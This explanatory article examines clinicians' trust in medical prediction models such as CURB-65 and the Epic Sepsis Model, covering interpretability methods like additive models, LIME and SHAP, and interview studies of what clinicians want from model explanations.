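# Clinicians' Trust in Medical AI and the Demand That Models Reflect Accepted Medical Knowledge

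## Clinical prediction models, evidence-based practice and trust

Clinicians' trust in medical AI is the confidence that doctors, nurses and other health workers place in computer models that inform patient care. Hospitals already use such models widely, mostly to estimate risk, such as which patients with pneumonia may die or which patients on a ward are developing a dangerous infection. Many clinicians say that good accuracy is not enough for them to trust a model unless it also relies on information that evidence-based practice recognises. Whether this demand is reasonable depends on how the models work, how medicine comes to accept a fact, and what trust is.

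### A bedside score and a sepsis alert

A clinical prediction model combines several pieces of information about a person to estimate the chance of an outcome, either present (diagnosis) or future (prognosis). Moriarty, Castleton and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* that some models come with an instruction about what to do next, while others only inform a discussion.

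CURB-65 is one of the simplest of these models. A hospital doctor assessing an adult with pneumonia gives one point for each of five findings: confusion, raised urea in the blood, a respiratory rate of 30 breaths a minute or more, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, puts the risk of death below 3% for a score of 0 or 1, between 3% and 15% for a score of 2, and above 15% for a score of 3 or more. NICE advises doctors to consider inpatient care for patients who score 3 or more.

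The five findings are the model's features, meaning the pieces of information it uses. A feature's weight is how much it counts towards the result, and in CURB-65 every weight is one. The statistics behind the score were less tidy. *Defining community acquired pneumonia severity on presentation to hospital* (2003) pooled 1,068 patients from the UK, New Zealand and the Netherlands, 9% of whom died within 30 days, and used logistic regression on 80% of the data to find what predicted death. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability:

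p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is a feature, and each b is the weight that best fits the data. Raising x by one unit multiplies the odds of the outcome by e^b. Being 65 or older multiplied the odds of death by 3.5, and low albumin (a blood protein) multiplied them by 4.7. The final score includes a point for age but none for albumin, because it uses only information available at the first hospital assessment. It still separates patients well. Among patients with no points, 0.7% died, compared with 57% of those with all five.

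A model's training data are the patient records used to set its weights. The CURB-65 researchers held back 20% of their patients to test the finished score, and found a similar pattern in that group.

The Epic Sepsis Model does a related job, but its calculation is too complex to do at the bedside. Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a second version of the model in 2022 and reported that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Every 15 minutes, the software computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient using gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues,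 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own past patients. The score at which the alert caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a score of 30 would be well above that threshold at Michigan but below it at Emory.

Researchers usually report how well such a model ranks patients using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Version 2 reached 0.82 at its weakest site and 0.92 at its strongest. Version 1 had a much worse record. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63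 across 38,455 hospitalisations, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

A model with a respectable AUC can still produce many false alarms. At Michigan, where the AUC was 0.82, about 41 of every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis. An alert set to catch 60% of those cases fires for 25 of them and for about 160 (17%) of the other 959 patients, so only 13% of the patients it flags have sepsis. At the best of the four sites, 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A nurse or doctor who answers one of these alarms has good reason to wonder what triggered it.

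*Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) uses "black box" for algorithms with "no easily discernible logic" connecting the data about a case to the model's decisions. Its subject is deep learning, where a network may have millions of weights, none of which means anything to a doctor on its own. Commercial secrecy can also hide the logic of much simpler models. Version 1 of the Epic model was a logistic regression, the same kind of mathematics behind CURB-65, but it was proprietary.

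Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and its features included antibiotics. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that counts the prescription as a warning sign partly repeats the doctor's own suspicion. Wong and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for the model's poor performance. Hospital records describe what clinicians did as well as what was wrong with the patient, and a model can learn from either. One well-known pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk because it had learned from the effects of clinicians' actions.

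### How a medical fact comes to count as accepted

Evidence-based practice means basing clinical decisions on the best available research, the clinician's expertise and the patient's wishes. For treatments, randomised trials are usually given the most weight. Researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so a later difference between the groups is hard to attribute to anything but the treatment. They can't randomly assign characteristics such as age, so most risk factors are identified in studies that follow patients and record who does badly. A risk factor can predict an outcome well without causing it, and it is accepted when the same link appears in new groups of patients and fits what physiologists know about the disease.

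Guideline committees then review the research and turn it into advice. NICE's pneumonia guideline shows that accepted medical knowledge changes over time and has gaps. Its advice to sort patients by CURB-65 together with clinical judgement dates from 2014, while its advice on which scores suit a hospital bed, a "virtual ward" at home or discharge dates from 2025. For pneumonia that patients catch in hospital, the committee did not recommend any assessment tool and asked for more research.

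*Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3*, a set of recommendations on research into prognostic models, notes that some easily used models have been officially recommended without adequate evaluation. It recommends basing guidelines on impact studies, which test whether using a model improves outcomes for patients.

Clinicians still make the decision. NICE's *Pneumonia* (2025) expects them to take the guideline fully into account but does not oblige them to apply it, and they remain responsible for deciding what suits each patient. They have to be able to give reasons for their decisions, which is a large part of why they use scores. One of the 22 English general practitioners whom Moriarty and colleagues interviewed calculates FeverPAIN, a score for sore throats, more to persuade his patients than to inform his own judgement, because they accept a refusal of antibiotics more easily when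 he can point to something other than his own opinion. Another uses the Wells score for blood clots partly so that her notes will show she made a safe decision if a lawyer ever asks.

Hospital doctors have the same need. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians in Toronto. They saw an explainable model mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and they wanted its features to "align with current evidence-based medical practice". These two wishes fit together, because a colleague can check a reason like "he is confused and breathing 34 times a minute" at the bedside and look it up in a guideline, but can't do that with a bare score of 71 from a computer.

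### Why older scores seldom raised the question

Hospitals used prediction models for decades without much worry about whether staff could trust how they worked. A panel of clinicians chose the measurements and weights for the first version of APACHE, an intensive care severity score published in 1981. Early warning scores add up points for abnormal vital signs and prompt staff to call for help when the total is high. The first appeared in 1997, and by 2007 NICE was recommending such systems for all adults in acute hospitals, according to *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics*. Staff now calculate these scores hundreds of millions of times a year.

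Most of these scores were not written by clinicians, so clinician authorship cannot explain why clinicians trusted them in general. NEWS, the National Early Warning Score used in Britain, is an exception, because a group of experts chose its variables and points. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 34 articles that each described the development of a score. Three scores came from expert consensus, two modified an existing score, and the other 29 came from statistical analysis of patient data, including some machine learning.

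Nearly all of the scores use familiar variables. Respiratory rate appears in 30 of the 34, heart rate in 28, and oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure in 24 each. The scores built by prediction modelling used a median of seven features. A nurse who has never heard of regression can recognise these as signs she already watches for. This recognition seems to be why clinicians trust the scores, whether or not an expert chose the variables. Tonekaboni and colleagues observe that people do not regard rule-based scores of this kind as opaque or in need of a separate explanation.

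Early warning scores use recognisable features but have been poorly tested. Gerry and colleagues rated all 95 studies in their review at high risk of bias. Researchers had often discarded records with missing data, and only 15% of the external tests checked whether predicted risks matched the rates at which patients came to harm. Gerry and colleagues warn that the scores may perform less well than staff expect and could harm patients as a result. Some of the scores' success must also have come from the fact that they are quick to add up and that UK hospitals have to use one. Their long and mostly uncontroversial history is therefore weak evidence that familiar features make a model deserve trust, and better evidence that such features stop people from asking whether it does.

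### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Trust in a system is the belief that it will do what one needs when something is at stake. Reliance is acting on the system's output. Trust is warranted when the system is good enough for the use in question. Everyday speech doesn't distinguish between trust, reliance and warranted trust, but in a hospital one often occurs without the others.

Clinicians can rely on a model without trusting it. The general practitioners in Moriarty and colleagues' interviews described using some models because they find them useful and others because a payment target, a contract or a practice policy requires it. A doctor who fills in a score to meet a target and then follows the advice attached to it is relying on the score, whatever she thinks of it. A hospital that counted how often its staff followed a model would therefore learn little about their opinion of it.

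Doctors can also trust a model without following it in every case. A doctor may fully trust CURB-65 and still admit a patient who scores 1 if he cannot swallow tablets or has nobody at home to look after him. The score includes neither fact, and NICE tells doctors to consider such things alongside it.

Trusting a model without good grounds is dangerous. Several general practitioners took a model's acceptance by others as a sign of quality. Few read the original research, and endorsement by NICE was usually enough for them. One said that if her local consultants were using a tool, she would feel that it was reasonably well validated. That is a fair rule of thumb for a busy doctor, but it would have misled anyone who applied it to version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of US hospitals were using that version when researchers measured its AUC at 0.63.

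In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing that a model's reasoning matches what the user considers good reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which comes from the model's results in formal tests or the user's own experience. A clinician quoted in *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools* shows extrinsic trust in the VOCAL-Penn score, which estimates surgical risk for people with cirrhosis, because it proved more accurate than an older score. That reason does not depend on which features the score uses. Clinicians who ask for features that fit evidence-based practice are instead asking for grounds for intrinsic trust. Either kind of trust can be misplaced, because a model that did well in a test at one hospital may do worse at another,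 and a model whose reasoning looks sensible may still predict badly.

Clinicians' demand that models reflect accepted medical knowledge leaves three questions open. The first is what the demand means, since a model can use all the right features in ways that no guideline would support. The second is whether clinicians trust a model more when it meets the demand, which experiments can test. The third and hardest is whether clinicians should make it a condition of trust, and reject a model whose features look wrong even when it predicts well.

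## Seeing the whole model and explaining one prediction

A doctor can check a model against medical knowledge only if she can see how it uses its features. Global interpretability lets her see how the model behaves across all patients, and a local explanation shows why it made a particular prediction for one patient. Jin and colleagues connect global explanations with the kinds of knowledge a model encodes, and local ones with why a single example got its result.

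A model is a function f that turns a patient's features, x, into a score, f(x). Global interpretability concerns f for every patient the hospital might see, while a local explanation concerns f at one x and perhaps at a few values nearby. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, call an explanation complete when it gives enough information to compute the output for a given input. This is a good strict test of global interpretability. CURB-65 passes because anyone who knows its five findings can score a new patient on paper and say what would change if she were ten years older. A long series of gradient-boosted trees fails the test for any human reader, even one who has all the code.

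### Curves that cover every patient

CURB-65 is readable partly because it is crude: a patient's age counts for nothing at 64 and for a full point at 65. An additive model stays readable without the sudden step by giving each feature its own curve:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g usually converts that probability into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which contributions can be added. The baseline is b₀, and the curve fⱼ gives the amount feature j adds or subtracts at each of its values. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A total log-odds of 0 means a 50% risk of death, −1 means 27%, −2 means 12% and −3 means about 5%.

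Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a model of this kind to the records of 14,199 people with pneumonia. Its curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. That is a rise of 0.62, so being 86 rather than 50 multiplies the odds of death by e^0.62, or about 1.9. In a model made only of single-feature curves, that ratio would be the same for every patient, regardless of their other conditions, so a doctor could read the age curve once and apply it to all of them.

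The pneumonia model is slightly more complicated because it also has ten terms for pairs of features, shown as heat maps. One of them combines age with cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk, while among other patients risk rises with age. To see everything the model does with age, a reader has to look at the age curve and every heat map that includes age. This is still manageable, since the whole model has 56 terms.

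Looking at the curves can prompt questions that nobody had thought to ask. The age curve jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity or health insurance, and that the second may be an artefact. They can't confirm either explanation from the curve, because it shows only an association in the data. Adding or removing features and retraining the model would also change the shape of some other curves, because correlated features can stand in for one another. Seeing the whole model therefore teaches a doctor exactly how it scores patients, but less about pneumonia itself.

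Additive models can also be too large for a doctor to read in full. The same team built a second one, with 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Any term can be inspected, but no doctor would inspect them all. Caruana and colleagues explained the model's predictions for three patients instead of trying to present the whole model.

### Dividing the credit for one prediction

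Feature attribution is a local explanation that gives each feature a share of the credit for one prediction. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, names LIME and SHAP as the two methods that dominate practice. Both can work without access to the model's internals, by feeding it inputs and using the outputs. Methods that can do this were also the most common in the 198 medical papers that Prentzas, Kakas and Pattichis (2023) reviewed in *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain*.

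LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* Their illustration is a model that predicts flu, for which LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence in favour and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. To get such a list, LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record with some of the features removed, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, counting a copy more heavily the closer it is to the real patient. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

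L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates f near the patient, πₓ sets how near a copy must be to count, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weights in g are the explanation.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. It begins with the model's average prediction and reveals the patient's features one at a time, noting how much each one moves the prediction. The order can matter. Suppose a model adds a point only when a patient has both a fever and low blood pressure. Compared with a patient who has neither, whichever finding comes second gets the whole point. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each finding gets half. The general formula is

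φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, and v(S) is the prediction the model would be expected to make if only the features in S were known.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum, only this one has all three of these properties: the attributions add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This result is often given as the reason to prefer SHAP, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that it holds only once someone has chosen v. Suppose a patient's age is known but their urea is not. The analyst can fill in urea values from all patients, or only from patients of the same age. If older patients tend to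 have higher urea, the second choice moves some of the credit from urea to age, so the same prediction from the same model gets two different explanations.

*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) raises a broader objection. It considers a SHAP display that breaks a mortality score of 4 into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2, and argues that the user has only a black-box explanation of a black-box prediction unless she knows why those numbers are right and why adding them makes medical sense. This seems fair, though it applies nearly as well to the curves of an additive model. Curves and attributions both show what the model did with a feature, and someone with medical knowledge still has to decide whether that was reasonable.

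For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, the SHAP formula becomes very short:

φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

A feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the patient's distance from the average.

### A suspicious term that the explanation leaves out

The following model, which predicts the risk of death from a chest infection, is invented but realistic in form. It works in log-odds, with a baseline of −2.0 and three independent yes-or-no features.

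| Feature | Weight | Patients who have it | Attribution for a patient who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High urea | +1.2 | 30% | 1.2 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.84 |
| Age 75 or over | +1.0 | 40% | 1.0 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.60 |
| Diabetes | −0.6 | 10% | −0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.54 |

A patient with all three has a score of −2.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 − 0.6 = −0.4, which is a risk of 40%. The average score across all patients is −1.3, and the three attributions add up to +0.90, the difference between this patient's score and the average.

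Suppose the screen has room for only two factors. It shows high urea and old age, which both appear in CURB-65 in some form, so the doctor has no reason to object. She would object to the third factor, diabetes, which should make a serious infection more dangerous but which this model counts as protective. If the correct weight is +0.6, the patient's score should be +0.8 and the patient's risk 69%. Anyone who looked at the full model, which is just the first two columns of the table and the baseline, would spot the minus sign in seconds.

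The two-factor display would show the diabetes term for a patient with diabetes who lacks at least one of the other two findings, because the term is then one of the two largest by size. An alert doctor might notice the problem there. The display would omit the term for patients without diabetes, where its attribution is only +0.06, and for diabetic patients who are also old and have high urea, the group most likely to die.

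Sorting the factors by how much risk they add makes the problem worse. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 16 studies of what hospital staff think of explained predictions. One of their design recommendations is to list features in descending order of added risk. That is sensible for a busy ward, but in this model it puts diabetes at the bottom of the list for every patient who has it, because the diabetes term always lowers the predicted risk.

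One local explanation can therefore show a doctor that a model misuses a feature, but not that it uses all of its features properly. Many cardiovascular clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* felt that SHAP charts matched their experience. One was pleased to see NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, at the top, as they would have guessed. This match is good evidence about the largest bar on one patient's chart, but very little evidence about the rest of the model.

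Local explanations expose a fault well when it dominates the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on held-out data. LIME's explanation of a single message showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. One explanation was enough to discredit the whole classifier because the irrelevant words were at the top of the list.

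### What people call "global"

Researchers use the word "global" for at least five things, and only the first passes the strict test.

The full function is the model itself, in a form that people can read. Lundberg and Lee, whose method is for models that nobody can read, say that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". The full function shows every feature and the direction, shape and size of its effect, so a reader of the invented model can see the minus sign.

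Average feature importance is probably the most common meaning in medical papers. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* uses "global interpretability" for "population-level feature importance", which SHAP can supply. As *Explainable artificial intelligence in pancreatic cancer prediction* explains, SHAP values are inherently local, and researchers average their absolute values across patients to get a global summary. In the invented model, the averages are 0.50 for urea, 0.48 for age and 0.11 for diabetes. The bar for diabetes is short because few patients have the disease, and it has no sign because the averages use absolute values. A doctor looking at this chart would correctly conclude that the model relies on urea and age and uses diabetes a little.

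Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, criticise these bar charts for mixing up how strong an effect is with how many people it affects. They prefer a plot with one dot per patient for each feature, placed according to its attribution and coloured by the feature's value. In their model of long-term mortality, trained on 14,407 Americans, many medical tests had a long tail of dots to the right, representing a few people for whom an abnormal result strongly affected the prediction. Such a plot would also reveal the diabetes term, since a tenth of the dots would sit together at −0.54 in the colour for "has diabetes". Clinicians may dislike these plots, however, as participants in one study reviewed by Van Dort and colleagues complained of too many dots.

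From a list of inputs, a reader can learn which features a model receives, but not how it uses them. Even so, hospitals could have learned from such a list that version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotics as an input. In another study in Van Dort and colleagues' review, physicians tried a tool that scored the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and wrongly assumed that the score also used the vital signs and laboratory results on the same screen. A list of inputs would have corrected that mistake. It would not help with the invented model, because diabetes is a reasonable input for that model.

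A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate a complicated one, so that people can read it instead. Markus and colleagues describe surrogates that consist of short decision rules or a single decision tree. One common measure of a surrogate's quality is the percentage of patients for whom it gives the same answer as the original. A high percentage can be misleading. Suppose the invented model flags any patient whose risk is above 50%. A surrogate with one rule, "flag patients who are 75 or over and have high urea", agrees with it for 98.8% of patients. The other 1.2% meet the rule but also have diabetes, and the surrogate flags them while the model doesn't. The surrogate scores very well on this measure, but a doctor who read it wouldn't learn that the model uses diabetes.

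The loosest meaning is a general description of how a system works. It might explain that the software uses decision trees, was trained on the records of several hundred thousand patients and updates its score every 15 minutes. A reader could usefully learn from it that the training data were ten years old or came from a very different kind of hospital, but could not tell from it if the weight for diabetes were +0.6.

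At least one trial has compared local with global explanations for clinicians, and its result can apply only to the kind of global explanation its participants saw.

### When averages cancel out

Averaging can hide the size of a feature's effect as well as its direction. If a feature raises the risk in one group of patients and lowers it in another, its average effect may be close to zero.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, give a clean example. They generated 1,000 data points from the formula

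Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ × [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the square bracket is 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and each X is drawn evenly from between −1 and 1. When X₃ is negative, Y falls by 5 for each unit of X₂. When X₃ is positive, Y rises by 5. If X₂ were the dose of a drug and X₃ separated two kinds of patient, the drug would help one kind and harm the other.

Goldstein and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on these data and drew a partial dependence plot, a standard global summary. To make one, the analyst sets X₂ to the same value for every data point, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. The line was almost flat, which suggests that X₂ doesn't matter. They then drew a separate line for each data point, and about half the lines rose while half fell. The trees had learned the pattern correctly, but the opposite slopes had cancelled out in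 the average.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) calls this aggregation bias and attributes it to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. According to *Effector* (2024), the average curve of SHAP values has the same weakness. Plotting the individual SHAP values helps by showing the variation that the average hides. In Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised predicted risk more for younger people than for older people, which appears in the plot as a vertical spread of dots at 180. The usual bar chart of absolute SHAP values would rank X₂ as important in Goldstein's example but could not show that its effect reverses.

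Researchers have two main remedies. One is to measure how much an average hides. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) computes how far individual effects typically lie from the average effect. For a model that had learned Goldstein's formula perfectly, the average effect of X₂ would be zero everywhere, but the typical distance from it would be about 2.9. Since the effect never exceeds 5, that distance is a clear warning that the average hides large effects. The other remedy is to split the patients into groups within which a feature behaves consistently and draw one curve for each group. Herbinger and colleagues' method searches for such groups automatically. In Goldstein's example, the right split is at X₃ = 0, and the two resulting curves would fully describe the effect of X₂.

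An additive model with no pair terms can't hide opposite effects in this way because it can't represent them. Trained on the same data, it would learn a nearly flat curve for X₂. A doctor would see exactly how the model works, but it would still be a poor model because it ignores something that matters for every patient. This is a reason to include pair terms.

### When one patient's explanation is more useful

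Doctors are usually deciding what to do about one patient. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Local explanations are better suited to the first kind of trust. A doctor who sees that a high score comes mainly from a respiratory rate of 60 can count the patient's breaths and may find that the rate was mistyped. She could not have learned which number to check from the complete set of curves. Similarly, in one study reviewed by Van Dort and colleagues, dietitians looked up the factors behind a malnutrition score when they doubted it.

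The readmission model with 4,456 terms shows how much explaining one patient's prediction can add. Caruana and colleagues picked two patients whose predicted chance of readmission was about 93%, compared with an average of 9%. The first had been an inpatient 40 times, including 19 times in the last 12 months. For the second, the six largest terms were all drugs, including several used in chemotherapy or to control its side effects. Together, these terms added 1.54 to the score, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7. The two patients had nearly the same score for different reasons, so they would presumably need different help. Caruana and colleagues warn that six terms can't fully explain a patient's prediction, but report that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient.

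Each number in these explanations is a term of the model itself, read off the curve at that patient's value, so nothing is approximated. When LIME or SHAP explains a black box, the doctor also has to ask about faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation describes what the model does. *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on four health datasets and found that SHAP exactly reproduced the scores of a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, while LIME gave simpler but less faithful explanations.

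Local explanations can also catch faults that appear only after a model goes into use. Lundberg and colleagues studied a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, using data on 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. They used SHAP to divide the model's error on each procedure, rather than its prediction, among the features, and plotted each feature's share over time. As a test, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The change could not be seen in the model's overall error, but the plot for room 6 showed clearly when it began. The plot for general anaesthesia also revealed a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records. Reading the full model would not have uncovered either fault, because only the incoming data had changed.

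## What clinicians say they need from a model

The demand that a model's features fit evidence-based practice comes, in roughly those words, from ten interviews at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Interviews and surveys from 2024 to 2026 found a similar demand in other hospitals and specialties, though clinicians had quite different reasons for it, and some cared more about whether a model had worked on patients like theirs.

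### Ten interviews in Toronto

Tonekaboni and colleagues spoke to six clinicians from intensive care and four from the emergency department, half of them still in residency, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The researchers expected both departments to start using machine-learning tools and wanted to know beforehand what would make staff accept the tools.

Each clinician explained what "explainability" meant to them and then considered an imaginary tool. For intensive care, the tool used vital signs to warn of a cardiac arrest within minutes, and it had just raised an alarm for a patient the clinician was not worried about. For the emergency department, the tool ranked new arrivals by urgency and had put a patient who looked well in the high-risk group. Both scenarios start with a conflict between the model's output and the clinician's judgment, which is when people are most likely to ask for reasons.

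All ten clinicians said they needed to understand the clinically relevant features behind a prediction. The phrase about current evidence-based practice is the researchers' summary, not a quotation. Their published questions don't mention evidence-based practice, so the clinicians seem to have raised it themselves, but the quoted remarks are looser than the summary. A senior emergency clinician said that staff would be nervous if a model departed from the current clinical protocol and nobody knew why, which leaves room for a departure that someone can explain. A senior intensive care clinician wanted to see the equation and its weights, unless they were too detailed to be helpful.

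The clinicians expected to see which features mattered for the patient in front of them (a local explanation) and which mattered across the whole population (average feature importance, one kind of global explanation). A doctor could have both and still not notice that a model treats a risk factor as protective, as in the invented model with the diabetes term. Later research has paid more attention to local explanations. Of the 16 articles on explainability in the systematic review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, 14 stressed explanations that come after the model's output, and only four discussed doctors' concern with the explainability of the model itself.

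The clinicians in Toronto did not expect perfect predictions. They would accept a less accurate model as long as they knew why it fell short, for example because it had no access to part of a patient's history. They cared about measures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases a model catches, when a tool was new. Whether they kept using it depended on whether it was repeatedly right about their own patients, which gave them a sense of when it worked and when it didn't. They would presumably stop using a model that kept raising false alarms, even if its features were impeccable.

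Ten people from one children's hospital can't show how common these views are. If a quarter of all such clinicians disagreed, ten chosen at random would still be unanimous about one time in 18. Tonekaboni and colleagues instead approached people who were convenient to reach and already familiar with clinical machine learning, most of whom knew of research in the field or took part in it. The researchers report that by the end the interviews were producing no new themes about explainability, which suggests they had heard the main reasons clinicians in this group would give. Neither tool existed, so none of the clinicians had to act on a prediction.

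### Reasons for wanting familiar features

Clinicians want models to use familiar features partly because they need to justify their decisions. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands for *Clinicians' Voice*, and one of them separated this need from trust. This clinician said that you can trust a device and still be responsible for the decision, and that it is hard to feel comfortable with that responsibility "when it's not your own thought". A familiar feature helps because the clinician can adopt it as her own reason. If she needs such a reason, better accuracy figures won't fully satisfy her, because they give her grounds for believing the model but no reason specific to the patient.

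Familiar features also help when the model and the clinician disagree. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed a mock-up of a risk tool to 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The tool displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer keeps the virus under control. One participant would open the explanation only if the tool's risk level differed from their own estimate.

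Kelly and colleagues interviewed five Danish psychologists who were trying out a model that suggests which of four online treatments suits an applicant. One invented applicant had low scores on all the questionnaires the psychologists usually relied on, and they found the case difficult. The model suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to an answer in which the applicant had reported having a phobia. Several of the psychologists had missed that answer. They could check it in the record and see at once why it mattered, so the explanation changed their minds for a good reason. An unfamiliar feature could not have given them such a reason so quickly, even if it predicted just as well.

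Clinicians also want to know where a model will fail. The HIV staff looked first for the viral load, which is the amount of virus in the blood, and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. But they also judged risk by whether a patient had housing, could pay for care and had a supportive family. One of them doubted that a model using only laboratory data could improve on their own judgement. The Danish psychologists had a similar worry about their model, which wasn't given what applicants wrote in their own words. That text might mention suicidal thoughts or show that the applicant wanted a kind of help the clinic didn't offer.

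A clinician who knows what information a model lacks has a good idea of when to overrule it, and a list of the model's inputs would be enough for this. About half of the Dutch clinicians brought up other background information unprompted, such as which data the developers had used and how they had tested the model. This information can also reveal a weakness, such as too few young patients in the training data, regardless of whether the features are familiar.

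### Recognising one's own reasoning

Clinicians trust a model more when it seems to think as they do. This reason comes closest to the original demand, but it is also the hardest to assess. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia, and 12 said that a match with their own understanding of the patient builds trust. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, the match that cardiovascular clinicians saw between SHAP charts and their own experience came up in 10 of the study's 15 interviews in Germany. One of the Danish psychologists thought the model reasoned like someone screening applications rather than like a clinician, so would use it to screen people but not to diagnose them.

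Some of this agreement came from how the studies were designed. The Danish model had learned from the treatment choices of the clinic's own psychologists, so its reasoning was likely to look familiar to them. In the German study, two experienced cardiologists had checked the patient case and the explanations for plausibility before the interviews began. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that participants were unlikely to see an explanation that looked absurd. Neither study can show how clinicians respond to a model that is accurate but reasons in an unfamiliar way.

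A model can match a clinician's own judgement without matching evidence-based practice. A doctor with outdated habits would probably find a model trained on her own past decisions reassuring. One of the psychologists trusted the model more because its output matched their own judgement, but added that both might be wrong.

Röber and colleagues found that a familiar explanation can also seem too simple. They showed participants a bar chart of feature importance, a set of rules, and an example of how a different input would have changed the prediction. Most preferred the bar chart because they could take it in at a glance. For complex decisions, however, one clinician found it "not believable" that so few factors could account for the result. Some thought the rules were closer to how doctors decide, though two worried that a long list would be too complicated to use on the spot.

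### Features that lead to an action

A feature can be well established in medicine and still not be useful to show clinicians. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of age, which isn't worth highlighting if staff would do the same for a patient of any age. A senior nurse in Rahman and colleagues' study said that listing length of stay adds little because everyone knows that patients who stay longer are more likely to develop complications. The Australian clinicians preferred trends in measurements they could investigate, such as breathing rate and blood pressure.

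One of the HIV clinicians had no use for a risk score because viral load already showed who was at risk. This clinician wanted something to intervene on instead. Another said a breakdown of the score would help because, if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, that would be the problem to fix first.

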